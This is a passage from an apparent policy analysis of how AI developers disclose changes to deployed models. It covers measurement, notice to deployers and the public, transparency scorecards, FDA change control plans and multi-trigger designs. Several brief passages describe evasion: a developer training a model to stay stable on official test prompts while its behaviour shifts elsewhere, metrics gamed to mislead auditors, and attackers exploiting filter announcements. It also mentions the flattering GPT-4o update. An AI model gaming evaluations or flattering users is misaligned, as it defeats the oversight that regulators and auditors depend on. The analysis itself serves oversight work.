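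This objection nearly rules out perplexity as a trigger for disclosure. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed the rewards used in later training, so the base model's perplexity would presumably have been the same before and after. The same is true of a model fine-tuned on insecure code, or one given a new system prompt. Perplexity could show that a developer had built a new generation of model, which is usually obvious, but not that the developer had changed the behaviour of an existing one.

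Perplexity is also hard to compare between models because models differ in how they split text into tokens, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 25. If one splits the passage into 25 tokens, its loss per token is 1.0, but if the other uses 20 longer tokens, its loss per token is 1.25. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for GPT-4o splitting text differently from GPT-4. Outsiders cannot check, because the test data are private.

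A company could also manipulate the number. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity, because it gives some real text a probability of zero. An auditor would spot that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. They still support the proposal as a first step towards slowing development, and think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test data. Under a disclosure rule, the temptation would be slightly different, because a company would want the new number to be neither much higher nor much lower than the old one.

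### Small changes that add up

Whatever a law measures, it has to specify which earlier version to compare the model with. Suppose a developer must disclose any update that changes a model's refusal rate by at least two percentage points. It releases one update a month, and each raises the rate by half a point. If the developer compares each version only with the one before, it never has to disclose an update, even though the refusal rate rises by six percentage points in a year.

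This can happen even if the developer isn't trying to avoid the rule, since frequent small updates are a normal way to improve software. The same can happen with compute. Twelve rounds of fine-tuning that each use 3 percent of the original training compute add up to 36 percent, which is more than a third. The live monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues had the same weakness. It compared each day's replies with the previous day's, so a company that changed a model slightly every day might never have set off the alarm.

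The solution is to compare each new version with the last one that the developer disclosed. In the refusal example, the difference grows by half a point with each update and reaches two points with the fourth, when the developer has to disclose the change. The fourth version then becomes the new baseline, so the developer has to disclose again after the eighth and twelfth updates, and users get three notices in a year instead of none or twelve.

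This also makes the measurement easier, since a test that cannot reliably detect a change of half a point may be able to detect a change of two. But the developer has to keep the old version available, or at least keep its answers to the tests. Keeping only the answers is cheaper, but they cannot show how the old version would have done on a better test invented later. For example, if nobody thought to measure sycophancy when a model came out, and the developer kept only the model's answers to mathematics questions, it could not later work out how much more flattering the model had become.

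## Who needs to know what changed, and what are they told now?

A measurement can show that a model has changed, but someone still has to decide whom to tell and what to tell them. A bank that has built a helpline on the model, a customer who uses the helpline and a regulator who investigates complaints about it would each use the information differently.

### Deployers

When a model changes, a deployer has to decide whether to retest its product, rewrite its instructions to the model or move to another model. So it needs notice before the change, a fixed version to use in the meantime, and a list of the tests on which the new version does better or worse. A bank can't work out from an announcement that the new model is smarter whether its helpline will still quote interest rates in the right format.

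Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, compared the policies and contracts of five developers and one host as they stood on 29 October 2026. The minimum notice the companies promised before retiring a generally available model ranged from none to six months. Facchini could check two of these promises against what happened. Mistral and OpenAI had each promised six months' notice but gave three. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes, so a deployer would struggle to enforce the promises.

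Many deployers don't act on the notice they do get. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for edits that moved software off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and matched 5,139 of them to official retirements. For models that had already shut down, an estimated 82 percent of the moves came after the shutdown date. Two coders read a sample of these late edits and classed only 40 percent as repairs to a live product. Most of the rest were planned changes that mentioned no breakage, or tidying up.

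Longer notice seems to help. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, 89 percent of the moves came late, compared with 13 percent when OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API. But leaving that API meant rewriting code, not just changing a model's name, which may have made people plan ahead. Even with six months' notice, 97 percent of the moves from an early vision version of GPT-4 came late.

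Some deployers didn't notice that the model was no longer available. In about 8 percent of the genuine moves in the sample, their software had hidden the error. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. If deployers can miss the loss of a model, they can easily miss an update that makes it slightly worse at arithmetic. Kim suggests putting warnings in the API's responses, because an email may go to a contractor who set up the account.

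### The public

Most people have no product to retest, but they need to know about changes that affect their safety, the advice they get or how a system treats them, and how to respond. Someone who asks a chatbot about drug interactions might check its answers with a pharmacist if they learn that a new version guesses more often. A rejected job applicant might have grounds for an appeal if the employer's ranking tool changed halfway through the hiring round.

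People can't be relied on to notice such changes themselves. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) reports an experiment in which 252 people used face recognition to look for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. Each person did eight searches, and software secretly chose one of two models for each. After every search but the first, participants judged whether the model had changed. They were right 49 percent of the time, about as often as they would have been by guessing. They reported a change 57 percent of the time when the model had changed and 62 percent of the time when it hadn't.

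The two models were very different. The old one returned 378 possible matches on average and the new one 20. Participants mostly relied on how accurate the results seemed, which also depended on the portrait they were trying to match. A chatbot gives its users more evidence of a change, and Mohanty and colleagues mention a backlash among users of the companion chatbot Replika when updates altered how it talked to them. People who talk to the same system every day may notice a change in its manner, but they are less likely to notice that its advice on medication has become less reliable, because they would already need to know the right answer.

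### Outside evaluators and regulators

An evaluator needs to know whether a published test result still applies to the system in use. New York City, for example, requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools, and employers can rely on the result for up to a year. Facchini tested whether an audit stays accurate for that long, using a similar task in which models decided how much to invest in a start-up. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied.

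In September 2025, the GPT-4.1 snapshot dated April 2025 gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than other founders. A year later, under the same snapshot name, the gap was about €13,000, and an advantage for founders with French names had disappeared. The overall pattern of bias had changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), but no single effect passed the strictest test. Facchini also had no record from 2025 of the model name that OpenAI's server returned, and had to rely on the code that made the requests to identify the model.

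The clearest change in results under an unchanged model name appeared within five weeks. When Facchini tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it gave elite founders about €37,000 more than others. By mid-October, the gap had grown by about €34,000. Facchini repeated the test only once and could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or how it ran the model.

An old audit still has some value, because the bias towards founders from elite universities appeared in all 16 runs, across models from five developers. But the size and form of the bias varied. An older DeepSeek model funded elite founders slightly more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 percentage points more often than others, but the gap in the amount fell to about €9,000. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have concluded that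 the bias had shrunk.

Regulators also need a record of past changes. If someone complains in October about advice they received in June, the regulator has to know which model, filters and instructions were running then. Researchers need the same information when they publish results from a model they don't control. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, require such papers to include a few repeatable checks for changes in the model.

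### A mental-health app

These needs can conflict. Suppose a company sells a chat app for people with depression. The app runs on a general-purpose model, which the company reaches through an alias. The developer switches the alias to a version that is warmer and refuses fewer questions. Most of the developer's customers are pleased. But in the app, the model becomes more likely to agree with a user who says her medication isn't working and she plans to stop taking it.

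The app company would have liked a month's warning and the results of any tests on medical conversations. It may be less keen to warn its own users. A notice would remind them that their confidant is a model any business can rent, and it might help someone who was harmed to sue. A more respectable reason for silence is that a frightened user might give up a tool that was still helping her. But the user has the most to lose from the change, and if she doesn't know the advice has changed, she can't ask her doctor about it.

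The app company knows that its users talk about medication, but it learns of the change to the model only if the developer discloses it. The developer may never have heard of the app. A law that put the whole duty to disclose on the developer, as California's SB 53 does, could leave the user with a report on a model whose name she has never seen. It would make more sense for the developer to tell the app company how the model's behaviour had changed, and for the app company to test the app and tell its users if the change affected them.

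Advance notice can also delay safety fixes. A developer that discovers a safety problem should fix it at once, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. A month's notice of that fix would have meant another month of bad advice. An app company that had tied its product to the faulty snapshot would also have kept the fault until it chose to switch. Deployers therefore have a good claim to advance notice of planned changes, but they can expect to hear about urgent repairs only when they happen or soon afterwards.

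An outside researcher's interests could also conflict with the app company's. Suppose she had published a study showing that the app handled crisis messages well. If the model then changed, she would want to know, so that clinics could stop relying on her results, but the company would have good reason to keep quoting them.

### What companies disclose now

The most detailed study of how AI companies disclose changes is the Silent Updates Scorecard, which Abraham and Bucknall published in August 2026. It uses 29 questions to assess developers on things like version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety reports. One person scored nine developers using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded the evidence for each answer. A separate set of four questions covered seven hosts.

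The developers scored 16.4 out of 37 points on average, or 44.4 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8, although Meta's API was partly closed to outsiders during the study. Six of the hosts met three of their four criteria, and Fireworks AI met two.

The average doesn't mean that developers disclose 44 percent of their changes. Nobody outside the companies knows how many changes there were. A developer also earns points for things that have little to do with any particular change, such as a setting that makes answers more repeatable. The individual answers are more informative:

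| What the developer provides | Developers |
|---|---|
| Version names or dates in the API | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Notes on changed behaviour in existing models | 3 of 9 |
| Notes on changes relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
| The exact version that it tested for safety | 1 of 9 |
| The exact version behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A way to confirm that the model in use is the one it tested | 0 of 9 |

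The companies are therefore fairly good at announcing new models and publishing test results, but poor at explaining how an existing model's behaviour has changed. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for instance, doesn't link the models it covers, "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", to the snapshots API customers request, which have names like "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Anthropic came closest to linking its test results to the model customers use by naming a fixed snapshot, though some of its results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions. Customers still have to trust that Anthropic's servers are running that snapshot with the same filters and instructions.

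Only one person scored the companies, which is a weakness. A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not score the companies independently. The paper also gives two different figures, three and four, for the number of developers that describe changes in behaviour. These problems matter less for the zeros in the table, because one counterexample would disprove a zero, and Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples.

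The hosting service Replicate offers better identification by labelling each version of a model with a hash, a code calculated from the version's contents that changes whenever they do. An evaluator can note the hash and request the same version later, though presumably she still has to trust Replicate to run it.

Contracts can also discourage outsiders from checking. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score for transparency, bans it explicitly. The other five have broader clauses against using their models to build competing products. Those clauses might not prohibit a university from testing a model for safety, but a cautious university lawyer could still advise against it.

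*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reached the same main result as the Scorecard. Its audit covered seven developers and six hosts, and none of the 13 let an outsider trace a published safety evaluation to the system in use. Its tests also found that the behaviour of deployed systems could vary with the language of the question, the company running the model and the date. The paper shares the Scorecard's central ideas and much of its vocabulary, and may be an earlier version of the same study with a smaller sample, so it is safer not to count the two as independent confirmation.

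More broadly, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that companies have become more secretive. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including a changelog and a policy on versions. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect new indicators and a different set of companies, but some companies also stopped publishing information, such as how much compute and energy AI21 Labs used in training.

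OpenAI was second from last among the six companies that the index has scored every year, yet it had the most points on the Scorecard. The index weights training data, energy use and models' effects on society heavily, so a company can be fairly open about its versions and still score badly on it. The Scorecard is the better guide for a deployer who wants to know about changes, while the index better reflects what a citizen might want to know about the company.

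### Whether the disclosures achieve their aims

Shen and colleagues describe three ways a disclosure can fail. They were writing about training data, but their argument applies to changes too.

The first is the specification gap, which affects safety reports. A report meant to show that the system people use is acceptably safe only partly does so if nobody can match the model it covers to that system. A changelog that records launches and prices but not behaviour has the same problem for deployers. A retirement notice serves them better, since they mainly need to know the date and the replacement.

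The second is the enforcement gap. Shen and colleagues base their warning on food labels, which people often propose as a model for AI. In 1994 the FDA tested random samples of food and found that 48 percent had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Nobody routinely checks AI changelogs for missing entries either, though this should be cheaper than testing vitamins. Outside monitors can already detect some changes for pennies a year, and a regulator could ask the company to explain any that are missing from its changelog.

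Finally, an impact gap occurs when accurate information changes nothing. After the US required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more foods began to list it, because a company risks less by declaring too much than too little. A developer could protect itself the same way by attaching "may affect safety" to every update, but nobody would learn anything from a warning that is always true.

Disclosure also has less effect if people have no alternative to switch to. Kim found that only 8 percent of the moves that named a new model went to a different company, and that breakage made no difference to this share. Developers therefore have little reason to fear losing customers, whether their notices are candid or poor. Notices can still help deployers prepare, even if they don't make developers behave better.

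### Trade secrets

Developers object that disclosure would help their competitors. xAI made this argument in its lawsuit against AB 2013, California's training data law. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge found the trade-secret claim too abstract.

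The law firm Jones Walker explains in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that the judge held only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The ruling left open whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and the advocacy group CAIDP, in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), expected a decision later that year. Hattingh notes in a commentary on the case that OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile published their own summaries. This suggests that a company can comply with a vaguely worded law while revealing little, which is reassuring for developers but limits what readers can learn from the summaries.

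The secrecy objection is weaker when a notice only describes changed behaviour. A notice that a model now refuses 4 percent more medical questions doesn't reveal its data or training methods, just as the name "high oleic soybean oil" doesn't reveal how the breeder produced the oil. Any competitor with an account could measure the refusals anyway. The case for secrecy is stronger when a notice would have to describe the change itself, such as the rules a router uses to choose between models. Even then, practice varies, and xAI itself has promised to publish Grok's system prompts. A developer could also give a regulator the technical details in confidence and tell deployers and the public about the effects.

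### Help for attackers

A detailed notice about a safety filter could help people get around it. If a developer announced that it had started blocking questions about a particular poison, attackers would learn that the old version had answered them and could look for a host that had not yet updated. A notice that a filter had become less strict would help attackers even more directly.

The developer can reduce this risk by leaving out the details and waiting to announce the change until the new filter is running everywhere. Anthropic publicly documented that it had redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights, so at least one leading developer thinks some disclosure of this kind is acceptable. A hospital's toxicology service may need to know more than the public. The developer could tell it privately that some questions about poisons will no longer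 get an answer, and arrange an exception.

Determined attackers can detect an unannounced filter change by sending the same forbidden question every day and seeing when the answer changes. The hospital is less likely to do this. There seems to be no published evidence on how much filter announcements help attackers in practice, so the case for withholding details rests on judgment. That case is much stronger for vague or delayed notices about filters than for silence about a change such as a model becoming more flattering.

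### Notices nobody reads

If companies announced every change, people would probably stop paying attention. Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, makes this argument about labels on AI-generated images and video. Cookie banners were meant to give people a choice, but many users now accept cookies everywhere out of habit. Partial disclosure can also mislead, as it can with GM labels. If a company announced only some of the changes to a chatbot, users might assume that nothing else had changed.

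Direct evidence on notices about AI models is scarce, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether people use a chatbot differently after being told it has changed. Mohanty and colleagues review studies of ordinary software, in which smart-home users found update notices confusing and many people turned off automatic updates after a bad experience. Those people could often refuse or postpone an update, which chatbot users usually can't do.

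The objection applies most strongly to sending everyone the same notices. Deployers can handle frequent notices if their software sorts them, for instance by sending an alert only when a change affects a model their product uses. But Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of the nine developers publish a changelog that software can easily read. They also propose different triggers for different kinds of change, which would keep minor edits out of the more serious notices.

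Journalists and researchers could read the technical notices on the public's behalf, as Shen and colleagues suggest for training data. That would work for a widely used chatbot, but few journalists will follow a small mental-health app. Its users would depend on the app company to show them a short message when they brought up medication, such as: "We recently changed how this app discusses medication. Please talk to your doctor before you stop taking it." Irfan proposes that regulators require evidence that people understand a label before counting it as effective. An app company could test its message in the same way before relying on it.

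## What could do better than a single threshold?

Under a single threshold, the one judgment that an update is not "significant" may free a developer from having to reassess the model, warn the businesses that use it or tell the public. But these duties don't always belong together. If an update makes the model's filter for questions about poisons stricter, that might justify warning a hospital that uses the model but not making a public announcement. Lawmakers could separate these decisions by approving some changes in advance, by setting different triggers for different duties, or by requiring developers to record every change and varying who is notified.

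### Changes approved in advance

US medical device law starts from a threshold as vague as those in the AI laws. A manufacturer generally needs new FDA clearance for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change to the device's intended use. Retraining an AI model can easily meet that test, so a company that wants to retrain every few months might have to apply for clearance each time.

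In December 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into the law. The FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance that the FDA reissued in August 2025, divides a plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each change the maker intends to make and how the device should perform afterwards. It also specifies whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every device will change in the same way or each hospital's version will adapt to local patients.
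- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

One of the FDA's examples is intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure suggest that a patient is becoming unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but suppose the original software catches 90 percent of emergencies and the plan lets that figure fall by at most two percentage points. If tests show that a retrained version gives significantly fewer false alarms and still catches at least 88 percent, the maker can release it, update the label and tell users. Every new version has to pass this comparison with the original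 software, so small losses cannot add up to a large one.

If the maker wants to advertise that the retrained version can also predict emergencies before they begin, it has to apply again, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

The maker must also follow the approved method. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. Its plan allows the retraining, but the company checks the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, so it needs a new application. A change plan therefore combines a product-based trigger, which depends on whether the updated device performs well enough, with a process-based one, which depends on whether the maker tested it in the agreed way.

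### A real update under a plan

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air they can breathe out after a deep breath). If that information is missing, the software uses the first version.

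*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The old version identified 34 of the 83 and the new one 37. Among the other 217 patients, the old version wrongly flagged 29 and the new one 26. These improvements are small enough to be due to chance, but the plan required only evidence that the new version was no more than ten percentage points worse.

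The new version passed easily. The share of cases it caught rose by an estimated 3.6 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1. But a ten-point margin is generous. If the results had been reversed, with the update finding three fewer patients, the interval would have run from −9.1 to +1.2, and the update would still have passed. Some of the paper's authors work for IMVARIA, and the full details of the model and its training are secret, so outsiders can judge the margin more easily than they can repeat the test.

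Under this system, the FDA decides in advance which changes are acceptable, and the maker then judges whether each update fits the plan. If the maker departs from the plan, the device would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded" under the same Act that governs food labels, and the FDA could have it seized. Most of the work comes at the start, when the company has to design tests for updates it has not built yet and FDA staff have to review those tests. The obvious way to evade the system is to ask for a broad plan or a wide margin. The FDA tries to prevent this by recommending that plans cover a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.

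A similar plan could work for an AI hiring tool or a mental-health app, because each has a fairly well-defined purpose. Writing one for a general-purpose chatbot would be much harder. The FDA requires planned changes to stay within the device's intended use, but a chatbot's users decide what to use it for. Neither US nor EU law requires an agency to approve a chatbot before its release, so nobody has the authority to approve its plan. A deployer could negotiate something similar in a contract, with agreed tests and pass marks for each new version, though a small deployer would have little power to insist on it.

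The EU's AI Act also exempts changes that a provider planned at the first assessment. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a 2026 paper, points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan has to be.

### How many devices have a plan, and what the public learns

Few makers use these plans. Of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4 percent) had one, according to *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7 percent).

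The counts are hard to reconcile. A third study, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, found that in 2025 the FDA cleared 22 radiology devices with plans. With the 28 from 2024, that makes 50, already more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three years. Inconsistencies in the FDA's own records may explain part of the difference. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices in the third study, the agency's public database didn't match the device's individual summary. If researchers can't easily tell which devices have a plan, patients and small clinics probably can't either.

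The FDA recommends that makers explain on the label that the device uses machine learning and has an approved plan, and that they update the label to describe the changes they have made and how the device now performs. It also recommends that the public summary, excluding any trade secrets, cover the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will hear about updates.

Of the plans that Dabek and colleagues studied, 90 percent came with a public list of changes and 72 percent came with all four elements they looked for. Among makers with a plan for notifying users, 70 percent used the label or instructions, 33 percent a notice in the software, 30 percent direct correspondence and 18 percent release notes. Many used more than one method. These users are often clinicians, so a patient might never learn that the software that read their scan had changed.

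The public summaries of radiology devices did not describe continuous monitoring of performance or how much drift would lead the maker to retrain. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) note in *AEGIS* that the FDA's guidance does not specify which measurements, at what levels, should prompt a company to update a device or return to an earlier version. They also point out that a gradual decline in accuracy does not count as an adverse event, so it doesn't appear in the FDA's database of such events. A change plan mainly controls what the maker does to the device, so it helps less when the software stays the same and the patients change.

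### An approved update that harms another system

CERRE's hospital example shows a more basic limit. In it, a vendor recalibrates the surgical risk scores that other vendors' systems rely on. Suppose the old version gave a 75-year-old man a 9 percent risk of death or a major complication, and the ward's alarm system monitors anyone above 8 percent more closely. The new version puts his risk at 6 percent, which may be a better estimate, but the 8 percent cut-off made sense only with the old scores. The alarm system now treats him as low-risk and alerts a nurse only after a larger change in his vital signs. It also feeds a fourth system, which helps staff allocate intensive-care beds and decide when patients can go home, so one mistaken classification could affect several decisions about his care.

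The scoring system's vendor could pass every test in its plan without discovering this, because the tests compare the scores with patient outcomes, not with the settings of someone else's alarm. A better plan would require the vendor to warn the hospital before recalibrating and to supply a table for converting old scores to new ones. The hospital would then have to test the systems together, since it may be the only organisation that knows how they are connected.

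Automatic monitoring could serve as a backup. Afdideh and colleagues built software that checks whether the data entering a medical AI system have changed. When they gave it records from a different hospital, it detected the difference in every batch of 500 patients or more, and it raised no false alarms on records from the original hospital. A similar monitor on the ward's alarm system might detect a shift in the risk scores. But the hospital might treat hundreds of patients before the monitor had enough data. The software also checks only the inputs, so it could miss a change in what a score means for a particular kind of patient if the overall spread of scores stayed the same.

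### Several triggers at once

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing phrases such as "material change" with three triggers, each of which leads to a different duty:

| Trigger | Condition | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Test scores move past a threshold, refusals change significantly, or a new dangerous capability appears | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Behavioural drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift past a threshold | Update the documentation |
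| Component | The developer changes a part such as the system prompt, a filter, the router, search or tools | Log the change within a fixed period |

A tester can measure drift by converting each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places answers with similar meanings close together. If the new version's answers lie far enough from the old version's, the developer has to update its documentation. Abraham and Bucknall also suggest measuring how reliably the model produces the format a customer has asked for. This would suit the bank whose helpline has to quote interest rates in a particular format, because a new version could answer more questions correctly and still break the bank's software by adding a friendly sentence before the number.

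The component trigger does not require anyone to predict a change's effect. When OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt in April 2025 to reduce its flattery, this trigger would have required it to log the edit, which its release notes left out. The earlier update that caused the flattery might have met the drift trigger if the fixed prompts included emotional conversations, but probably not if they were all mathematics and programming questions.

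The list of components also has a gap, because it covers the system around the model but not the weights or their precision. If a host compresses a model or a bank fine-tunes one, and the resulting changes stay below both of the other thresholds, nobody has to record anything. Lawmakers could close this gap by adding the weights to the list.

Abraham and Bucknall leave regulators and developers to negotiate the numerical thresholds and which behaviours matter. The AEGIS software shows one way to set the thresholds. Afdideh and colleagues tested it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The original model detected 72.3 percent of cases. After they retrained it on data that included another hospital's patients, it detected 70.2 percent. That was above the absolute minimum of 66 percent, but the fall of 2.1 points exceeded the permitted 1.5, so the software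 sent the new model for clinical review.

A rule for general-purpose AI could similarly combine a fixed level for dangerous capabilities with an allowed amount of change in the everyday performance that deployers depend on. AEGIS uses illustrative numbers and sets most of its test conditions to check whether the software reaches the right decision, so it doesn't show that 1.5 points is the right tolerance for a sepsis model, let alone for chatbots.

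Under this system, a regulator or standards body would choose the tests and thresholds, so the developer would have less discretion than under a bare "significant change" rule. The developer would also have higher costs, because it would have to run many tests on each update. Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist because of these costs, and because fixed thresholds would expose them to more audits and leave them less freedom to make silent updates.

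A developer could evade the capability and drift triggers by training its model to keep its answers stable on the official prompts while its behaviour changed elsewhere. Regulators could replace some of the prompts regularly and let approved outsiders use secret ones. Abraham and Bucknall think this would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. But a developer that fails a secret test will find it hard to check or contest the result.

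The system works best for models a developer runs on its own servers. Once anyone can download the weights, thousands of other companies may modify and run the model, and the original developer can't log changes it doesn't know about.

### Protection for outside testers

Outsiders can check a developer's results only if they are allowed to test its models, and many developers' contracts discourage such testing. Abraham and Bucknall point to July 2025, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause against building competing products. Press reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns.

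Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a legal safe harbour, which would protect people who test models in good faith for auditing, academic research or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the developer within a fixed period. They compare this with existing protections in copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblowing.

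If testers had to notify the developer before they started, the developer could treat their requests differently. Requiring notice only before publication would let the developer correct mistakes but not prepare for the test. The ban on commercial purposes could also exclude some of the most useful testers. Employers in New York City commission independent audits of their hiring tools, and an auditor who charges a fee has a commercial purpose even if the results serve the public. It would be better to exclude tests that help someone build a rival model and to protect paid auditors who publish their methods.

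### Sorting updates by type

In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society proposes sorting updates by what they add. A developer would have to do a full risk assessment after expanding a model's capabilities, adding a feature or offering the model on a new platform. Minor improvements and changes to developer tools would need a simpler assessment or none, and regulators would encourage safety updates.

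The paper cites a precedent in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which has a lighter procedure for some models derived from one that a developer has already assessed. By analogy, a developer should not have to restart its assessment after an update that neither increases capabilities nor weakens safeguards. This is sensible in principle, since fixing a spelling mistake in a menu, for example, should not require a company to repeat its tests on biological weapons.

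But the top tier is broad. It covers the same kinds of update that The Future Society counted as potentially increasing systemic risk, so each developer in its study would have had to do about one full assessment a month. Launching an existing model in a phone app may justify checking how the app handles new users, but it gives little reason to test again whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

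The lower tiers may be too lenient. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update of April 2025 to have subtle effects, so it could reasonably have classified the update as a minor improvement and skipped the full assessment. A safety update can also harm some users, such as when a stricter filter blocks questions from a hospital's toxicology service. The type of update can help decide how much to test at first, but the test results should be able to move the update into a higher tier.

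The Future Society also recommends clear thresholds, monitoring of how updates affect behaviour over time, and standard public documentation for every model change. Such documentation could support a different approach, in which the developer records every change and who is told about it depends on its effects.

### A full record with different notices

A developer could keep a complete version record. Each entry would give when the change was made, which part changed, which users received it, an identifier for the new version and any tests the developer had run. The software that releases updates could create most of each entry automatically, so nobody would have to decide whether a change was important enough to record.

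The record would have helped after Grok praised Hitler in July 2025. It would automatically have included the code update and the full prompt before and after it, even though xAI could not have given notice of an accident it did not know about. Investigators could have compared the two prompts the next morning, and a regulator would not have had to rely on the company's own account.

Deployers would receive technical notices drawn from the record, including test results, before each change except urgent safety fixes. They could choose which subjects to be notified about, so the toxicology service would hear about changes to filters for poisons and the bank would hear about changes in formatting.

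The public would receive a notice only if a change had one of a short list of effects, which lawmakers or a regulator would fix in advance. The list might include:

- noticeably different advice about health, money or a personal crisis
- a change in how a system ranks or selects people
- weaker protection against dangerous or abusive answers
- a new use of people's conversations or personal data

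A fixed list resembles the allergen list on a food label. It will leave out some things that people care about, but a company can't avoid disclosing a listed effect by arguing that it is not material. The list would still need thresholds for what counts as "noticeably different", but these would be easier to set than a general test of significance because each would concern one effect. For example, a regulator could limit how often a model supports a user's plan to stop treatment without suggesting that they see a doctor.

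The company closest to the user should give public notice. If the company behind the mental-health app tested a new version of the model and found no change in its own product, it would record the result but would not have to notify its users.

Keeping the record would cost little, since most developers must already track what they release to be able to fix it. Testing for the listed effects would cost much more, especially for small deployers. A regulator could reduce that cost by publishing standard tests for common uses, such as health advice and hiring, and by requiring developers to share their own results.

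A dishonest company could leave changes out of the record or alter entries later. To expose alterations, the regulator could require the company to publish a hash of the record every day. The hash would not reveal the record's contents, but if the company altered an old entry, the record would no longer match the published hash. Hashes would not expose changes the company never recorded, though outside monitors could catch some of them.

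Abraham and Bucknall suggest three measures that could help a regulator find less obvious problems: the number of versions without a changelog entry, the number of retired versions without a retirement notice, and the number of changes per note about behaviour. If a developer recorded 200 changes in a year but described a change in behaviour only twice, the regulator would have good reason to examine a sample of the other 198, though most might be harmless.

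A company could evade the rule more subtly by not testing for the listed effects, so that it never had anything to report. The rule would therefore have to require companies to test for any listed effect that was reasonably likely, as well as to notify. Companies could also write vague notices such as "improved responses". Requiring a set format that included the test and its results before and after the change would make that harder.

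### Five changes under five rules

The table below applies each design to the five test cases. The first column of results assumes the developer judges significance itself, as under California's SB 53. The column for an approved plan assumes an agency has the power to approve one, and the column for several triggers follows Abraham and Bucknall's list of components.

| Change | "Significant change" only | Disclose every change | Approved plan | Several triggers | Full record, different notices |
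|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line system prompt edit | Probably nothing | Public notice | Release if the plan covers it and tests pass | Log entry, and more if behaviour shifts enough | Record, and notice to deployers if answers change |
| Stricter filter on poisons | Probably nothing | Public notice, which may help attackers | Release if the plan covers it and tests pass | Log entry, and full evaluation if refusals change enough | Record, and private notice to the hospital |
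| Weights compressed from 16 bits to 4 | Probably nothing | Public notice | Release if accuracy stays within the margin | Nothing unless tests detect a large enough shift | Record, and notice to deployers of the new precision |
| Bank fine-tunes a model on helpline transcripts | Open to dispute | Public notice from the bank | Release if the bank's plan covers it and tests pass | Nothing unless tests detect a large enough shift | Bank's own record, and notice to customers if advice changes |
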